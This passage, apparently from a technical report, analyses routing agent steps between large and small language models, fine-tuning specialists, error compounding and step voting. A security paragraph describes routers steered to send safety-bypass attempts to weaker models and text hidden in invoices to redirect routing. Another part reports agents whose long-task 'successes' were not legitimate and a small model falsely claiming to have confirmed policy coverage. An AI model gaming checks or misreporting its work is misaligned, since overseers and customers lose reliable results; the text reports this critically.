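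The researchers work at Fastino Labs, an AI company, and built their own router. It was also no more accurate than the random choice, which makes their criticism of the other routers more believable.

Earlier benchmarks found similar results. *LLMRouterBench* (2026) compared ten routing methods using more than 400,000 results from 33 models. Most performed about equally well, and several recent ones, including commercial routers, didn't reliably beat a simple baseline. All did far worse than an ideal router that always picks a model that can answer. *The Routing Plateau* (2026) compared 21 methods on five benchmarks. According to Wang and colleagues, it found that routers learn broad patterns but little about the individual question.

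These tests used standalone questions, so they don't establish how well routing works inside an agent. The type of step is a useful clue there, and extracting a field may differ from planning a claim far more than one exam question differs from another. But neither AgentRouter nor Planner-as-Router includes a comparison with random choice, and the results for Planner-as-Router suggest it would have had difficulty doing better.

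Testing a router inside an agent is also harder. Benchmarks usually record each model's answer once and then look up the answers a router would have chosen. *The Replay Gap* (2026) argues that this fails for agents, because a different action at one step changes what the agent sees at the next. If the small model searches for the wrong policy number, the recorded steps that follow no longer apply. A sound test has to continue the run from that point with the new model, which costs much more. *TwinRouterBench* offers both a test on recorded steps and a live test that runs tasks to the end.

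Routers can also create security problems. The survey *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference* (2026) describes work showing that routers trained on people's preferences can send attempts to bypass safety rules to weaker, less safe models. Attackers can also add text that pushes requests towards the expensive model. If a router reads the documents in a claim, someone could hide such text in an invoice.

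### OpenAI and the GPT-5 router

The best-known router, released with GPT-5 in August 2025, chose between a fast model and a slower reasoning model for each ChatGPT message. According to *GPT-5 Takeoff Encounters Turbulence*, its choice depended on the type and complexity of the request, the tools needed and any explicit instruction such as "think hard". The router also learned from users' behaviour.

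Many users disliked the new system. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI soon fixed faulty routing and brought back the older GPT-4o for paying users. OpenAI also added manual "Fast" and "Thinking" modes beside "Auto", although chief executive Sam Altman expected most people to want Auto (The Decoder, *ChatGPT users can now toggle Auto, Fast, and Thinking modes*).

OpenAI then reduced the router's role. In December 2025, it stopped switching models automatically for users on the Free and Go plans, who got the fast model unless they chose otherwise. OpenAI said this was to "maximize choice", while Gizmodo presented it as a way to cut costs. In March 2026, OpenAI moved automatic switching for paying users into a settings menu. When GPT-6 arrived in ChatGPT in October, a user's plan largely determined the model. Free and Go users got GPT-6 Luna, and most others got GPT-6 Sol.

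This history shows that people notice when the quality or style of answers changes from one message to the next. It doesn't show that the router chose badly, because users were also objecting to the loss of a model they liked, and OpenAI had financial reasons to change the defaults.

OpenAI has since returned to automatic model choice for agents. Its "dots", which keep working on a user's tasks between conversations, ran on GPT-6 Astra when they launched in September 2026. *ChatGPT Dots are getting smarter* (Sood, 2026) reports that in November OpenAI added the faster GPT-6.1 Terra and let dots choose a model for each task or combine several. A dot's user may discover a poor choice of model only in the finished work, whereas a chat user who gets a poor answer can switch to Thinking and ask again.

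## How a small model is prepared to take over a step

Small models often need preparation before a router can hand them a step. *Iterate on an LLM, Serve on an SLM* (2026) describes a production system whose developers tried five ready-made small models, none of which matched the quality of larger ones. Qwen3-8B produced malformed tool calls in 23% of cases. A builder can prepare a small model by training it further or by changing the instructions and tools around it.

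### NVIDIA's conversion procedure

*Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* sets out six stages for moving a working agent from a large model to small ones:

1. Log the agent's calls, including the prompt, the output and the contents of any tool calls. Leave out calls in which the model talks to a user, and encrypt the logs.
2. Clean the data. Collect 10,000 to 100,000 examples, then remove personal, medical and other sensitive details. Software can mask names or paraphrase internal documents.
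3. Group recurring tasks. A clustering program puts similar calls together and might find, for instance, thousands that extract fields from police reports.
4. Choose one or more small models for each group, based on their abilities, licences and memory needs.
5. Fine-tune each model on its group's examples.
6. Repeat, retraining the specialists and the router as new data comes in.

In fine-tuning, the training software gives an already trained model an input, compares its output with a recorded answer, and adjusts the model's parameters slightly to make that answer more likely. In distillation, the answers come from a larger model, so the small model learns to imitate it.

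The logs of an agent that runs on a large model contain many such answers, including the large model's mistakes. If the large model sometimes mistakes a report's filing date for the accident date, a small model trained on those answers will learn to do the same. The NVIDIA researchers suggest filtering the examples by whether the whole run succeeded, but this helps only if the insurer can tell which runs succeeded.

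The claims agent reads one police report per claim, so an insurer with 100,000 claims a year would collect 10,000 examples of that step in about five weeks. An insurer with 5,000 claims a year would need two years.

In an appendix, the researchers estimate that specialists could take over 60% of model calls in MetaGPT, which imitates a software company, 40% in Open Operator, which automates workflows, and 70% in Cradle, which operates programs through their screens. All three agents are open source. The researchers based these estimates on their judgement of what kinds of call each agent makes and which looked routine. They didn't replace any models or check whether the agents still finished their tasks. The share of calls a small model takes over also differs from the share of cost it saves. In the claims example, the small model takes 70% of the steps but saves only 43% of the bill when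 both caches are warm.

### Specialists for single steps

*Iterate on an LLM, Serve on an SLM* describes much the same process. The developers refined the prompt on a large model until the agent behaved as they wanted, then replayed the prompts from more than 500 recorded batches of work to get 11,600 training examples. After fine-tuning, Qwen3-8B scored 0.913 for agreement on cases held back from training.

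*Adaptive Data Flywheel* (2025) reports that NVIDIA replaced a 70-billion-parameter model with a fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter one in its staff assistant, which serves over 30,000 employees. The smaller model, which decides where to send each question, was 96% accurate and cut the delay by 70%.

At Airbnb, a fine-tuned model with 2 billion effective parameters checks content for breaches of the company's price transparency rules. Gibson and Elmalaha report in *Frontier quality at 1% of the cost* that it matched frontier models in quality, responded in under a tenth of a second, and cost about a hundredth as much. Airbnb calls this model thousands of times a minute, which keeps its GPUs busy.

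Both of these specialists choose from a fixed set of answers. *Terminus-4B* describes one that runs terminal commands for a coding agent, a more open-ended job. This specialist reduced the main agent's token use by up to about 30% without lowering its benchmark scores. Because the baseline agent had no helper, much of the saving probably came from keeping long command output out of the main agent's record. A large model in the same role could also do this, but it would cost more.

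A model can be much smaller if it has less to decide. In *Should SLMs be in the Driver's Seat?* (2026), a large model writes a program that calls a small model to answer narrow questions. When answers were limited to yes or no, a choice from a list, a number or a short text, a 2-billion-parameter model agreed with a 9-billion-parameter one 91.6% of the time, while the larger model agreed with itself 97.0% of the time. Models under 2 billion parameters solved no tasks when they had to run the whole agent loop.

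### Training a whole workflow into one model

A builder can also train a small model to carry out an entire procedure. In *Compiling Agentic Workflows into LLM Weights*, Dennis, Patil and colleagues (2026) did this for travel booking, technical support and insurance claims. The insurance procedure, the most complex of the three, has a flowchart with 55 nodes, each standing for a turn in the conversation. Not counting loops, the flowchart has 2,381 possible paths of 9 to 39 turns.

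To make the training data, a program picked a path through the flowchart and set details such as the type of claim and the customer's personality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then wrote the conversation turn by turn. Qwen3-8B was trained on 2,700 of the resulting 3,000 conversations, little more than one per path. The trained model gets a one-line prompt and no flowchart.

The researchers compared it with Sonnet 4.5 in two setups, one with the whole flowchart in Sonnet's prompt and one in which an orchestrator built with the LangGraph framework gave Sonnet the instructions for one node at a time. Each system handled 200 claims, and Sonnet also played the customers. Sonnet then scored the conversations from 1 to 5 without being told which system had produced them. The failure rate for Sonnet with the whole flowchart comes from a companion paper, Dennis, Diamond and colleagues (2026), *In-Context Prompting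 Obsoletes Agent Orchestration for Procedural Tasks*.

| Insurance test | Trained 8B model | Sonnet, flowchart in prompt | Sonnet, orchestrator |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Task success | 4.47 | 4.78 | 4.42 |
| Accuracy of information | 4.40 | 4.78 | 4.45 |
| Consistency | 4.51 | 4.82 | 4.39 |
| Handling of changes and ambiguity | 4.81 | 4.96 | 4.38 |
| Naturalness | 4.92 | 5.00 | 4.58 |
| Failed conversations | 9% | 5% | 17% |
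| Average time | 43 s | 53 s | 121 s |

The small model scored 92% to 98% as high as Sonnet did with the flowchart, but its conversations failed nearly twice as often. A conversation counted as failed if it scored 3 or lower for task success.

Sonnet wrote the training data, played the customers and marked the results, so it may have favoured a model trained to write like it. The researchers therefore had GPT-4.1 mark everything again. The small model's task success score fell to 4.16, compared with 4.79 for Sonnet with the flowchart and 4.64 for Sonnet with the orchestrator. The small model scored higher than the orchestrator only when Sonnet was the judge.

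The orchestrator may also have been a weak baseline. In the travel test it failed 24% of the time with Sonnet, while a different orchestrator running an untrained 3-billion-parameter model failed 4.5% of the time. This gap is hard to explain unless something was wrong with how the first orchestrator passed the conversation from node to node.

More fundamentally, the test covered only dialogue, with no documents to read or databases to query. In one published conversation, the small model tells a customer that it has confirmed the policy's coverage and can authorize a rental car, although it has no policy records to check. The judge gave that conversation full marks for task success. A real claims agent that did this would be making promises for the insurer without knowing whether the policy covered them.

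Dennis and colleagues calculate that the small trained model costs 462 times less per insurance conversation than Sonnet with the flowchart. A factor of about 65 comes from the lower price per token, and about 7 from the shorter prompt, since Sonnet has to process the flowchart again at every turn. The calculation assumes that the rented GPU is always handling 64 requests at once and that Sonnet has no prompt cache, so the flowchart is billed at the full input price each time. Even if the GPU were busy only 5% of the time and a cache cut Sonnet's bill by 90%, which is more than a cache could really save, the small model would still cost less than half as much. Setting it up cost $50 to $80 in data and computing, excluding staff time.

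This monolithic agent uses one small model for the whole conversation, with no router or orchestrator, so a builder who wants the low price of a small model doesn't have to split the work between models. Small models can also have the advantages of a single context, such as access to what the customer said ten turns earlier.

### When cheap fine-tuning is enough

The training above changed every parameter in the model. The NVIDIA procedure suggests a cheaper method called LoRA, which leaves the original parameters alone and learns a small correction to them. If a layer's parameters form a matrix $W$ with $m$ rows and $n$ columns, the corrected layer, leaving out a scaling factor, is

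$$W' = W + BA,$$

where $B$ has $m$ rows and $r$ columns, and $A$ has $r$ rows and $n$ columns. The number $r$, called the rank, is small. For a layer with 4,096 rows and columns and a rank of 128, LoRA trains about 1 million numbers instead of 17 million.

Dennis, Shabahang and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Knowledge Is Not Low-Rank*, found that LoRA doesn't work well for whole procedures. On the insurance flowchart, it scored 2.10 for task success at rank 128, compared with 4.47 for full fine-tuning on the same data. They also found that even the best possible rank-128 correction would capture only 43% of the change that full fine-tuning made to the model, measured by squared size.

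In the travel test, the LoRA models reached the end of at least 95% of conversations, but they did so by skipping decision points or leaving out required information. One of them also predicted the text of unseen conversations better than the fully trained model did. A builder who relied on that measure, the usual one during training, would have picked the worse model.

LoRA did work in *Iterate on an LLM, Serve on an SLM*, where the task was narrower. It may therefore be enough for a small model that extracts five fields from a police report, but not for one that handles the whole claim.

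### Adapting the instructions instead of the model

In *Better Harnesses, Smaller Models*, Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) changed the small models' harnesses without training the models. A large model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, read the records of failed runs and rewrote the small model's harness, including its instructions, tools and checks. The method kept a new version if it scored better on a set of test cases.

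One task was to review a company's equipment requests and keep each department within its budget. Google's Gemma 4, with 26 billion parameters, got 75.0% right in a general-purpose harness. The rewritten harness gave it a step-by-step plan and fewer tools, and blocked it from sending the same message twice. Gemma's score rose to 98.3%, slightly above the 97.3% that Gemini got in the general-purpose harness, at 8% of the cost.

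Across seven business tasks, the rewritten harnesses raised Gemma's average from 31.4% to 80.2%. Gemini averaged 89.7% and cost about 25 times as much. Weaker models did much worse, and the 8-billion-parameter Ministral 3 reached only 25.0%. Results also depended on how repetitive the work was. In a controlled test on two of the tasks, accuracy fell from 89.1% to 68.0% as the researchers added more kinds of workflow.

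Gemini never got an improved harness of its own, so the comparison doesn't show how well or how cheaply it could have done the work with one. Yang and colleagues put the set-up cost at $20 per task, which the savings repay after 13 runs on average. But they ran each search three times and kept the best result, so the true figure is nearer 40, which is still very few for a task a company does every day.

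*Matching a Frontier Model at 7% of the Inference Cost* (Nambiar, 2026), a banking experiment published in December 2026, took a similar approach. Nambiar observed that different models can fail in different ways when given the same prompt, and adapted the instructions to each model. The experiment tested three budget settings on tasks set aside for testing, and one configuration sent difficult situations to a larger model. As the title indicates, this matched a frontier model at 7% of the cost of running it.

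The 7% figure excludes the cost of developers' time. If the claims agent's 36-cent bill also fell to 7% of its current level, the insurer would save about 33 cents a claim. At an assumed $80 an hour, 100 hours of development would cost $8,000, which equals the savings from about 24,000 claims.

Nambiar's method also needs a way to tell successful runs from failed ones, which an insurer may not have.

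### Specialists for regulatory text

*Transforming AI from Generalist Tools to Specialised Teammates* (Ashton-Lelliott and Wardrop, 2025), a study published through Cambridge's business school, compared a specialist model with general models at tagging pages of financial regulation. The study used 713 pages of anti-money-laundering rules and 164 possible tags, such as one for enhanced checks on customers. It measured accuracy with an F1 score, which is 1 when a model assigns exactly the right tags and falls when it adds wrong tags or misses right ones.

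| Model | F1 score | Cost of one run |
|---|---:|---:|
| RegGenome specialist | 0.58 | $0.20 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.42 | $16.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.39 | $94.45 |
| GPT-5 | 0.31 | $15.54 |
| Mistral 3 Instruct, before fine-tuning | 0.31 | $0.26 |

RegGenome made the specialist by fine-tuning the Mistral model on documents that experts had tagged, so nearly all of its advantage comes from that training. In part, it learned how these experts apply these particular tags, which the general models had to work out from a prompt. This is a fair advantage if the buyer wants exactly those tags. But a score of 0.58 means the specialist still makes many mistakes, and the study presents it as an aid to human analysts rather than a replacement.

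The model has 24 billion parameters, more than twice the NVIDIA researchers' usual limit for a small model. Its cost covers only the roughly three minutes that the GPU was working. At the same rate, a GPU left on all day would cost about $96, as much as running Gemini on 4,300 pages. The lead author works for RegGenome, which converts regulations into data for companies and regulators.

The specialist also gave almost exactly the same answers on every run, while most of the rented models varied. The untrained Mistral model was just as stable, so this consistency came from controlling the server and its random settings rather than from training.

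### Keeping a specialist up to date

A small model that does well at first can become less accurate as its work changes. When an insurer changes a procedure, someone can edit a large model's prompt, but a small model trained on the old procedure needs retraining. Dennis and colleagues estimate that retraining takes 30 to 50 minutes on eight of NVIDIA's H200 GPUs, or 3 to 4 hours on one older A100.

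The estimate is based on only 50 test conversations. If the new version really fails 9% of the time, a test that size will usually show between one and nine failures, too wide a range to tell whether it is better or worse than the old version.

Unfamiliar inputs are harder to notice than a change of procedure. When Ashton-Lelliott and Wardrop tested a version of the RegGenome model on categories it had not been trained on, it scored 0.38, below Gemini's 0.42. The general models also scored low on new subjects. The best of them scored 0.31 on cryptocurrency rules, compared with 0.50 for a specialist model trained on the subject.

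Synthetic data can help with rare cases because the builder can generate as many examples as needed, but someone has to think of the cases first. A flowchart for generating insurance claims won't produce a police report filed on the day the policy began unless its designer realized this could cause trouble.

Builders can also use a specialist's failures to improve it. *Pioneer Agent* (2026) describes a system in which a large model groups a specialist's logged failures, runs tests to confirm the weakness and writes corrected examples. The system then retrains the specialist on a mix of these and older examples, so that it doesn't lose what it already knew, and tests it on both the failures and cases it used to get right. In *SLM Finetuning for Natural Language to Domain Specific Code Generation in Production*, Nair, Kowalczyk and colleagues (2026) trained a small code-writing model further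 for one customer's needs without making it worse in general.

Repairs like these depend on someone noticing the failures. Retraining, the last stage of the NVIDIA procedure, has a related difficulty because after the switch the logs contain the specialist's own answers instead of the large model's. Training on them would teach the specialist to repeat those answers, including the mistakes. The insurer would need to keep sending a sample of reports to a large model or a person to get fresh answers.

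Comparisons with general models also become less useful as newer models come out. According to *Backbase banking AI beats GPT-4.1 in live deployment* (Bacudo, 2026), a July 2026 study by the software company Backbase found that its 12-billion-parameter banking model resolved a share of customer queries 7.1 percentage points higher than GPT-4.1 did. GPT-4.1 was more than a year old by then, and the general models in the Cambridge study also date from 2025.

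Prices change as well. The 462-fold saving in the insurance test is relative to Sonnet 4.5, which costs $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. Claude Haiku 5.5 costs a thirtieth of that. If Haiku could follow the flowchart equally well with the same number of tokens, the saving would shrink to about 15-fold, and renting Haiku would be cheaper if the specialist's GPU were busy only 5% of the time.

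## How errors accumulate over many steps, and how checking limits them

A small model that gets 97% of its steps right looks almost as good as a large one that gets 99% right. Over a 20-step run the difference becomes much larger, because a single wrong step can spoil the result.

### The product rule

Suppose a run succeeds only if every step does, and steps fail independently of one another. If $p_t$ is the probability that the model does step $t$ correctly, given correct input, a run of $T$ steps succeeds with probability

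$$P = p_1 \, p_2 \cdots p_T.$$

When every step has the same success rate $p$, this is $p^T$. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, solve for the length at which a model's success rate falls to $s$:

$$H_s = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}.$$

A model that gets 97% of its steps right has an even chance of finishing about 23 steps. At 99% the figure is 69 steps, and at 99.9% it is 693. A gain of less than one percentage point can therefore allow runs ten times as long, which is why Sinha and colleagues argue that benchmarks of short tasks understate progress.

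In the claims example, suppose the large model gets 99% of steps right. The monolithic run then succeeds 82% of the time. If the small model takes the 14 routine steps and gets 97% of them right, the success rate of the modular run is

$$0.99^6 \times 0.97^{14} \approx 0.61.$$

These rates are invented, like the prices. To process 99% of claims correctly, either agent would have to make no more than about one mistake in 2,000 steps.

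### The cost of failed runs

Let $L$ be the insurer's average loss, in dollars, from a failed run. With warm caches, a monolithic run costs 35.7 cents and a modular run 20.3 cents. The modular design is cheaper overall only if

$$0.203 + 0.385L < 0.357 + 0.182L,$$

so a failed run has to cost less than about 76 cents. At the $40 an hour assumed earlier for staff who review extractions, that pays for 68 seconds of work. Correcting a claim would almost certainly take longer.

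The modular design does better if the insurer notices every failure immediately and can run the claim again. If each attempt has the same chance of success, a correct result costs an average of 44 cents with the monolithic design and 33 cents with the modular one. But rerunning a claim helps only if a second attempt can succeed where the first failed.

Checking the small model's work changes the result more. If a checker catches and repairs four fifths of the model's errors, the error rate at the routine steps falls from 3% to 0.6%, and the run succeeds 87% of the time. The modular agent is then more reliable than the unchecked monolithic one, and cheaper if the checker costs less than 15 cents a claim. A checker that detects only badly formatted answers, which made up a quarter of the errors in the earlier cascade example, would raise the success rate to just 68%.

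The large model could use a checker too. If the same checker repaired four fifths of the model's errors at the routine steps, the monolithic run would succeed 92% of the time. Assuming the checker costs the same in both designs, the modular design would be cheaper overall as long as a failed run cost less than about $3. A fair comparison would therefore include the checker in both designs.

### Errors that cluster

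Errors often aren't independent in practice. Some claims come with poor scans or contradictory documents, and a model may make most of its mistakes on those. Suppose the small model makes all its mistakes on one claim in ten, where it gets only 70% of the routine steps right. Its average accuracy on routine steps is still 97%, but the modular run now succeeds 85% of the time instead of 61%, because most of the mistakes fall in runs that would have failed anyway from another mistake.

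If the large model's mistakes at those steps cluster in the same way, the monolithic run succeeds 87% of the time. The modular design is then cheaper overall as long as a failed run costs less than about $7, nearly ten times the earlier limit. The average error rates are the same in both calculations, so an insurer choosing between the designs also has to count failed runs.

The rule also treats every mistake as fatal, although some do no harm and an agent can correct others. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, looked at failed runs in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) and found that newer models were much better than GPT-4 at adapting after a mistake instead of repeating an action that hadn't worked. In the claims agent, the large model's final review gives it a chance to correct a wrong amount before the payment goes out.

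### Error rates that change during a run

Mistakes can also make later mistakes more likely, as Singh and colleagues' tentative figures for Planner-as-Router suggested. Sinha and colleagues tested this with a task that required no planning or knowledge. They gave models a dictionary that assigned numbers to common words. At each turn the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total.

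Nearly all the models got the first turn right almost every time, but even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without a mistake. Larger models stayed accurate for more turns than smaller ones that were just as good on the first turn. A builder who tests a small model on single steps could therefore overestimate how well it will do after many turns. The risk is smaller if the small model gets a fresh, short context each time, because every step is then like the first turn.

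To find out why accuracy fell, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with artificial ones and varied how many were wrong. With a fully correct history, models of more than 200 billion parameters were still nearly perfect at turn 100. The models made more mistakes as the share of wrong answers in the history rose. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning, and suggest that it happens because language models learn to continue a text in keeping with what came before.

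Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering didn't have this problem, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Reasoning also let models do far more in one turn. GPT-5 could add up 2,176 numbers with at least 80% accuracy, while DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, both very large models, couldn't manage more than six without reasoning. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and leading models now usually reason first. But a builder may turn reasoning off in a small model to save time, and self-conditioning could then return if that model reads the whole record.

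Asking models to recheck their earlier answers had limited benefit. Gemma 3 models did better at first, but the extra text filled their context windows sooner, and accuracy then fell sharply. Qwen3's reasoning models hardly improved and sometimes made arithmetic errors while rechecking. Showing the model only its most recent turns worked better, though this task suits that approach because the latest total contains everything the model needs.

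Shortening the context had the opposite effect in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026), which tested nine mostly older models, including GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku, on tasks such as keeping several account balances up to date. Success fell faster with the number of steps when the models saw a shortened history than when they saw all of it. The difference from Sinha and colleagues' result probably depends on what the shortening removes. A model extracting dates doesn't need to see the invoices, but a model deciding whether the accident fits the damage may need an earlier detail that nobody thought to pass on.

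A constant error rate per step described Mittal's results better than the alternatives in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. It fit less well in the task closest to real agent work, in which a model followed a hidden chain by calling a tool at each link. GPT-4o mini succeeded every time with four links and 20% of the time with eight. A constant error rate that gave 20% success at eight links would give about 45% at four, so success fell more sharply between four and eight links than it would have at a constant rate.

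Mittal also found that accuracy per step fell from 58% in the first third of long runs to 44% in the last third, and concluded that the risk of error rises during a run. But if a wrong balance carries over into later steps, measured accuracy can fall even when the risk of a new mistake stays the same. Sinha and colleagues avoided this problem by scoring each update on its own, regardless of whether the total it started from was correct.

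Making a task longer can reduce accuracy even on its opening steps. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) reports four experiments with two open reasoning models, which were asked for either a certain number of steps or twice as many. In every experiment, accuracy on the steps that both versions shared was lower in the longer version. The biggest cause appeared to be the longer lists that the model had to read in the prompt. This is some evidence for giving a model only the material for its own step, although the task was artificial.

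*Beyond pass@1* (2026) also found, in 23,392 runs with ten open models, that several models ranked quite differently on ability than on reliability over long tasks. A builder choosing a model for long tasks therefore needs to test it on long tasks. Adding a memory system to the agents made them less reliable on these tasks.

### Success against task length

Many measurements of longer tasks use human working time instead of steps. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an agent's 50% horizon as the task length, in human expert time, at which the agent would have a 50% chance of success. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR doesn't count a thousand separate one-hour problems as a thousand-hour task, because they are easy to divide up. Longer tasks in its collection may therefore also be harder.

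Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute that a task would take a human. This is the product rule with very small steps. The agent's 50% horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, would then work like the half-life of a radioactive substance, and doubling the length of a task would square the success rate. An agent with a 50% chance of doing Monday's work would have a 25% chance of doing both Monday's and Tuesday's. Its 80% horizon would be about a third as long as its 50% horizon, and its 99% horizon about a seventieth as long.

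Results for 2026 models don't fit a constant failure rate well. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6 a 50% horizon of about 12 hours. With a constant failure rate, its 80% horizon would be almost four hours. But according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, METR's May 2026 risk report put the public frontier at about 12 hours for 50% success and only 1.5 hours for 80%.

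In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, gave up the constant rate after Gus Hamilton fitted a more flexible curve to METR's data:

$$S(t) = e^{-(t/\lambda)^{\kappa}}.$$

Here $S(t)$ is the success rate on tasks of length $t$, and $\lambda$ sets the time scale. If $\kappa$ is 1, the failure rate is constant. Hamilton found $\kappa$ values of about 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people, which would mean that the risk of failure falls as a task goes on. The 99% horizon is about 1/1,200 of the 50% horizon when $\kappa$ is 0.6, compared with 1/70 when $\kappa$ is 1. For an agent with a 50% horizon of 12 hours, the 99% horizon is therefore about 37 seconds when $\kappa$ is 0.6 and about 10 minutes when $\kappa$ is 1.

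METR's curve fits slightly better than Hamilton's and gives a 99% horizon about 20 times as long, so Ord considers estimates at that level deeply uncertain. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, partly because measuring one would take many more very short tasks.

Zhao shows that we can't tell from these curves whether the risk falls during a task. Suppose half of all tasks are easy and half are hard, each with a constant failure rate. The agent soon fails most of the hard ones, so most of the long tasks it completes are easy. The combined curve then looks as if the risk were falling, although it is constant within every task. Ord had mentioned this possibility in a 2025 footnote. Zhao proves that some mix of tasks could produce the same curve even if the risk rose during each one.

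Repeated attempts at the same task give clearer evidence that tasks differ. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, METR's GPT-5 agent always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR normally makes six attempts at each task. If every attempt had an independent 50% chance of success, all six would have the same outcome on only about 3% of tasks. According to an analysis that Zhao cites, attempts at the same task across METR's data had the same outcome 83% of the time, compared with about 60% expected under independence.

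If the same is true of insurance claims, the insurer can't count on a second attempt succeeding after the first fails. The agent may fail a difficult claim every time, so the cost of 33 cents per correct result calculated earlier would be too low.

METR's estimates for the newest models are also uncertain. Its estimate for Opus 4.6 ranges from 5.3 to 66 hours, and it calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that capabilities were getting harder to measure. Automatic checks are part of the difficulty. Metavert reports that on tasks longer than eight hours, at least 16% of the runs counted as successes were later rejected by reviewers, who found that the agent hadn't solved the task legitimately.

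### Voting on every step

A checker that misses a fixed share of errors can't keep a very long run reliable. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes a system called MAKER that asks a model for the same step repeatedly, counting each answer as a vote, until one answer has $k$ more votes than any other. Each call covers one step, in a fresh context that contains only what the step needs.

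Suppose each answer is correct with probability $p$, and all wrong answers are identical, which is the worst case for voting. If the correct answer wins after the wrong one has received $n$ votes, it has received $n+k$. Any particular sequence of those votes has probability

$$p^{\,n+k}(1-p)^n.$$

Now swap every correct vote for a wrong one and the reverse. The wrong answer wins, with probability

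$$p^{\,n}(1-p)^{n+k}.$$

Every sequence in which the correct answer wins is therefore $\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^k$ times as likely as its mirror image. One answer always wins eventually, so the probability that it is the correct one is

$$p_{\text{win}} = \frac{p^k}{p^k + (1-p)^k}.$$

With $p$ at 0.97 and $k$ at 3, the vote goes wrong about once in 34,000 steps. A single answer would be wrong about once in 33. The whole run of $T$ steps succeeds with probability

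$$P = p_{\text{win}}^{\,T}.$$

To reach a target success rate $P^*$, the builder solves this for $k$ and rounds up. When $T$ is large, the result is close to

$$k \approx \frac{\ln T - \ln \ln (1/P^*)}{\ln \frac{p}{1-p}}.$$

The required lead therefore grows with the logarithm of the number of steps. Raising the lead by one vote divides the odds of a wrong decision by $p/(1-p)$, so the run can be longer by about the same factor without becoming less reliable. For a model that gets 99% of answers right, a lead one vote larger allows a run about 99 times as long.

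The cost follows from how quickly the lead grows. Each answer adds one vote to the correct side with probability $p$ and to the other side with probability $1-p$, so the lead grows by an average of $2p-1$. Reaching a lead of $k$ takes about $k/(2p-1)$ answers. If one answer costs $c$, the whole run costs about

$$C \approx \frac{cTk}{2p-1}.$$

A million-step run thus costs somewhat more than a thousand times as much as a thousand-step run, because $k$ is also larger. The system can collect the votes in parallel, so voting needn't add much time.

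The cost rises much faster if each call covers several steps. With $m$ steps per call, an answer is entirely correct with probability $p^m$. Meyerson and colleagues assume that it competes against a single wrong answer with one mistake in it, which has probability $(1-p)p^{m-1}$. Together the two make up a share of $p^{m-1}$ of all answers, and the rest don't help to decide the vote. The total cost becomes

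$$C \approx \frac{cTk}{p^{m-1}(2p-1)}.$$

This grows exponentially with $m$, but slowly at first. If $p$ is 0.99, putting 10 steps in each call adds 9% to the cost. Putting 100 steps in each call multiplies the cost by 2.7, and putting 1,000 in each multiplies it by about 23,000. By this formula, doing all 20 of the claims agent's steps in one call would add only about 21%. The cost argument for single-step calls is therefore strong for very long runs and weak for short ones.

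### A million moves without an error

Meyerson and colleagues tested MAKER on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player has to move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks this takes at least $2^{20}-1$ moves, or 1,048,575.

They used GPT-4.1 mini, a cheap model that doesn't reason before answering, for every move. The reasoning model o3-mini made fewer mistakes per move, but the run would have cost more. They needed a $k$ of 3 for a 95% chance of a perfect run. By the formula above, that is enough if at most about 0.36% of answers are wrong. The system made every move correctly. Without voting, the same model would have made about a thousand mistakes, at a rate of one per thousand moves.

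MAKER also discarded any answer that was longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format. Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong about 10% of the time, compared with roughly 0.1% for shorter ones. The reasoning in long answers was often confused and repetitive. If $a$ is the share of answers kept, the cost formula must be divided by $a$, but $p$ becomes the success rate of the kept answers, which is higher.

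Discarding long or badly formatted answers mattered mainly because those answers tended to be wrong on the same moves. If errors had been independent, the first two votes would both have been wrong on only one or two moves in the whole run. Meyerson and colleagues found many more such moves when they allowed long answers and used software to repair bad formatting, and fewer when they rejected those answers. Constrained decoding forces a model to follow the required format, so it would have hidden the bad formatting that served as a warning sign of these errors.

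One move in MAKER's run took 18 rounds of voting. The rules allowed only moving disk 2 onto disk 13, but in the published wrong answers the model had misread which disk was at the top of a peg and moved disk 13 instead. These answers described the resulting position in two different ways. Because MAKER compares the whole answer, including the new position, it split the wrong votes between two candidates. The correct answer eventually won, but a system that compared only the moves would have counted the wrong votes together.

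MAKER shows that a cheap model can be very reliable when its steps are small and the system can compare its answers. It doesn't show that mixing models helps, because it used one model in more than a million separate contexts. Meyerson and colleagues present the result as an advantage of multi-agent systems over a "monolithic" agent, but by "monolithic" they mean an agent with a single context.

### Where voting stops working

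The puzzle was unusually well suited to this method. Every prompt contained the strategy, which was to move the smallest disk one peg clockwise on every other turn and make the only other legal move in between. The model never had to work out the steps or decide what information to pass on, since the current position and the previous move were enough. An ordinary program could have followed the same instructions without a mistake. Meyerson and colleagues chose the puzzle because they wanted to test whether models can carry out a plan, not whether they can make one.

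They also tested the system on a less regular task, multiplying numbers of five or six digits, where it had to find the steps itself. Some calls proposed ways to split a problem in two, others voted on the proposals, and others solved the parts and combined the results. With enough votes, the system solved every five-digit problem and 95% of the six-digit ones. This required somewhat more than following a fixed strategy, but multiplication still divides into exact parts and has one correct answer.

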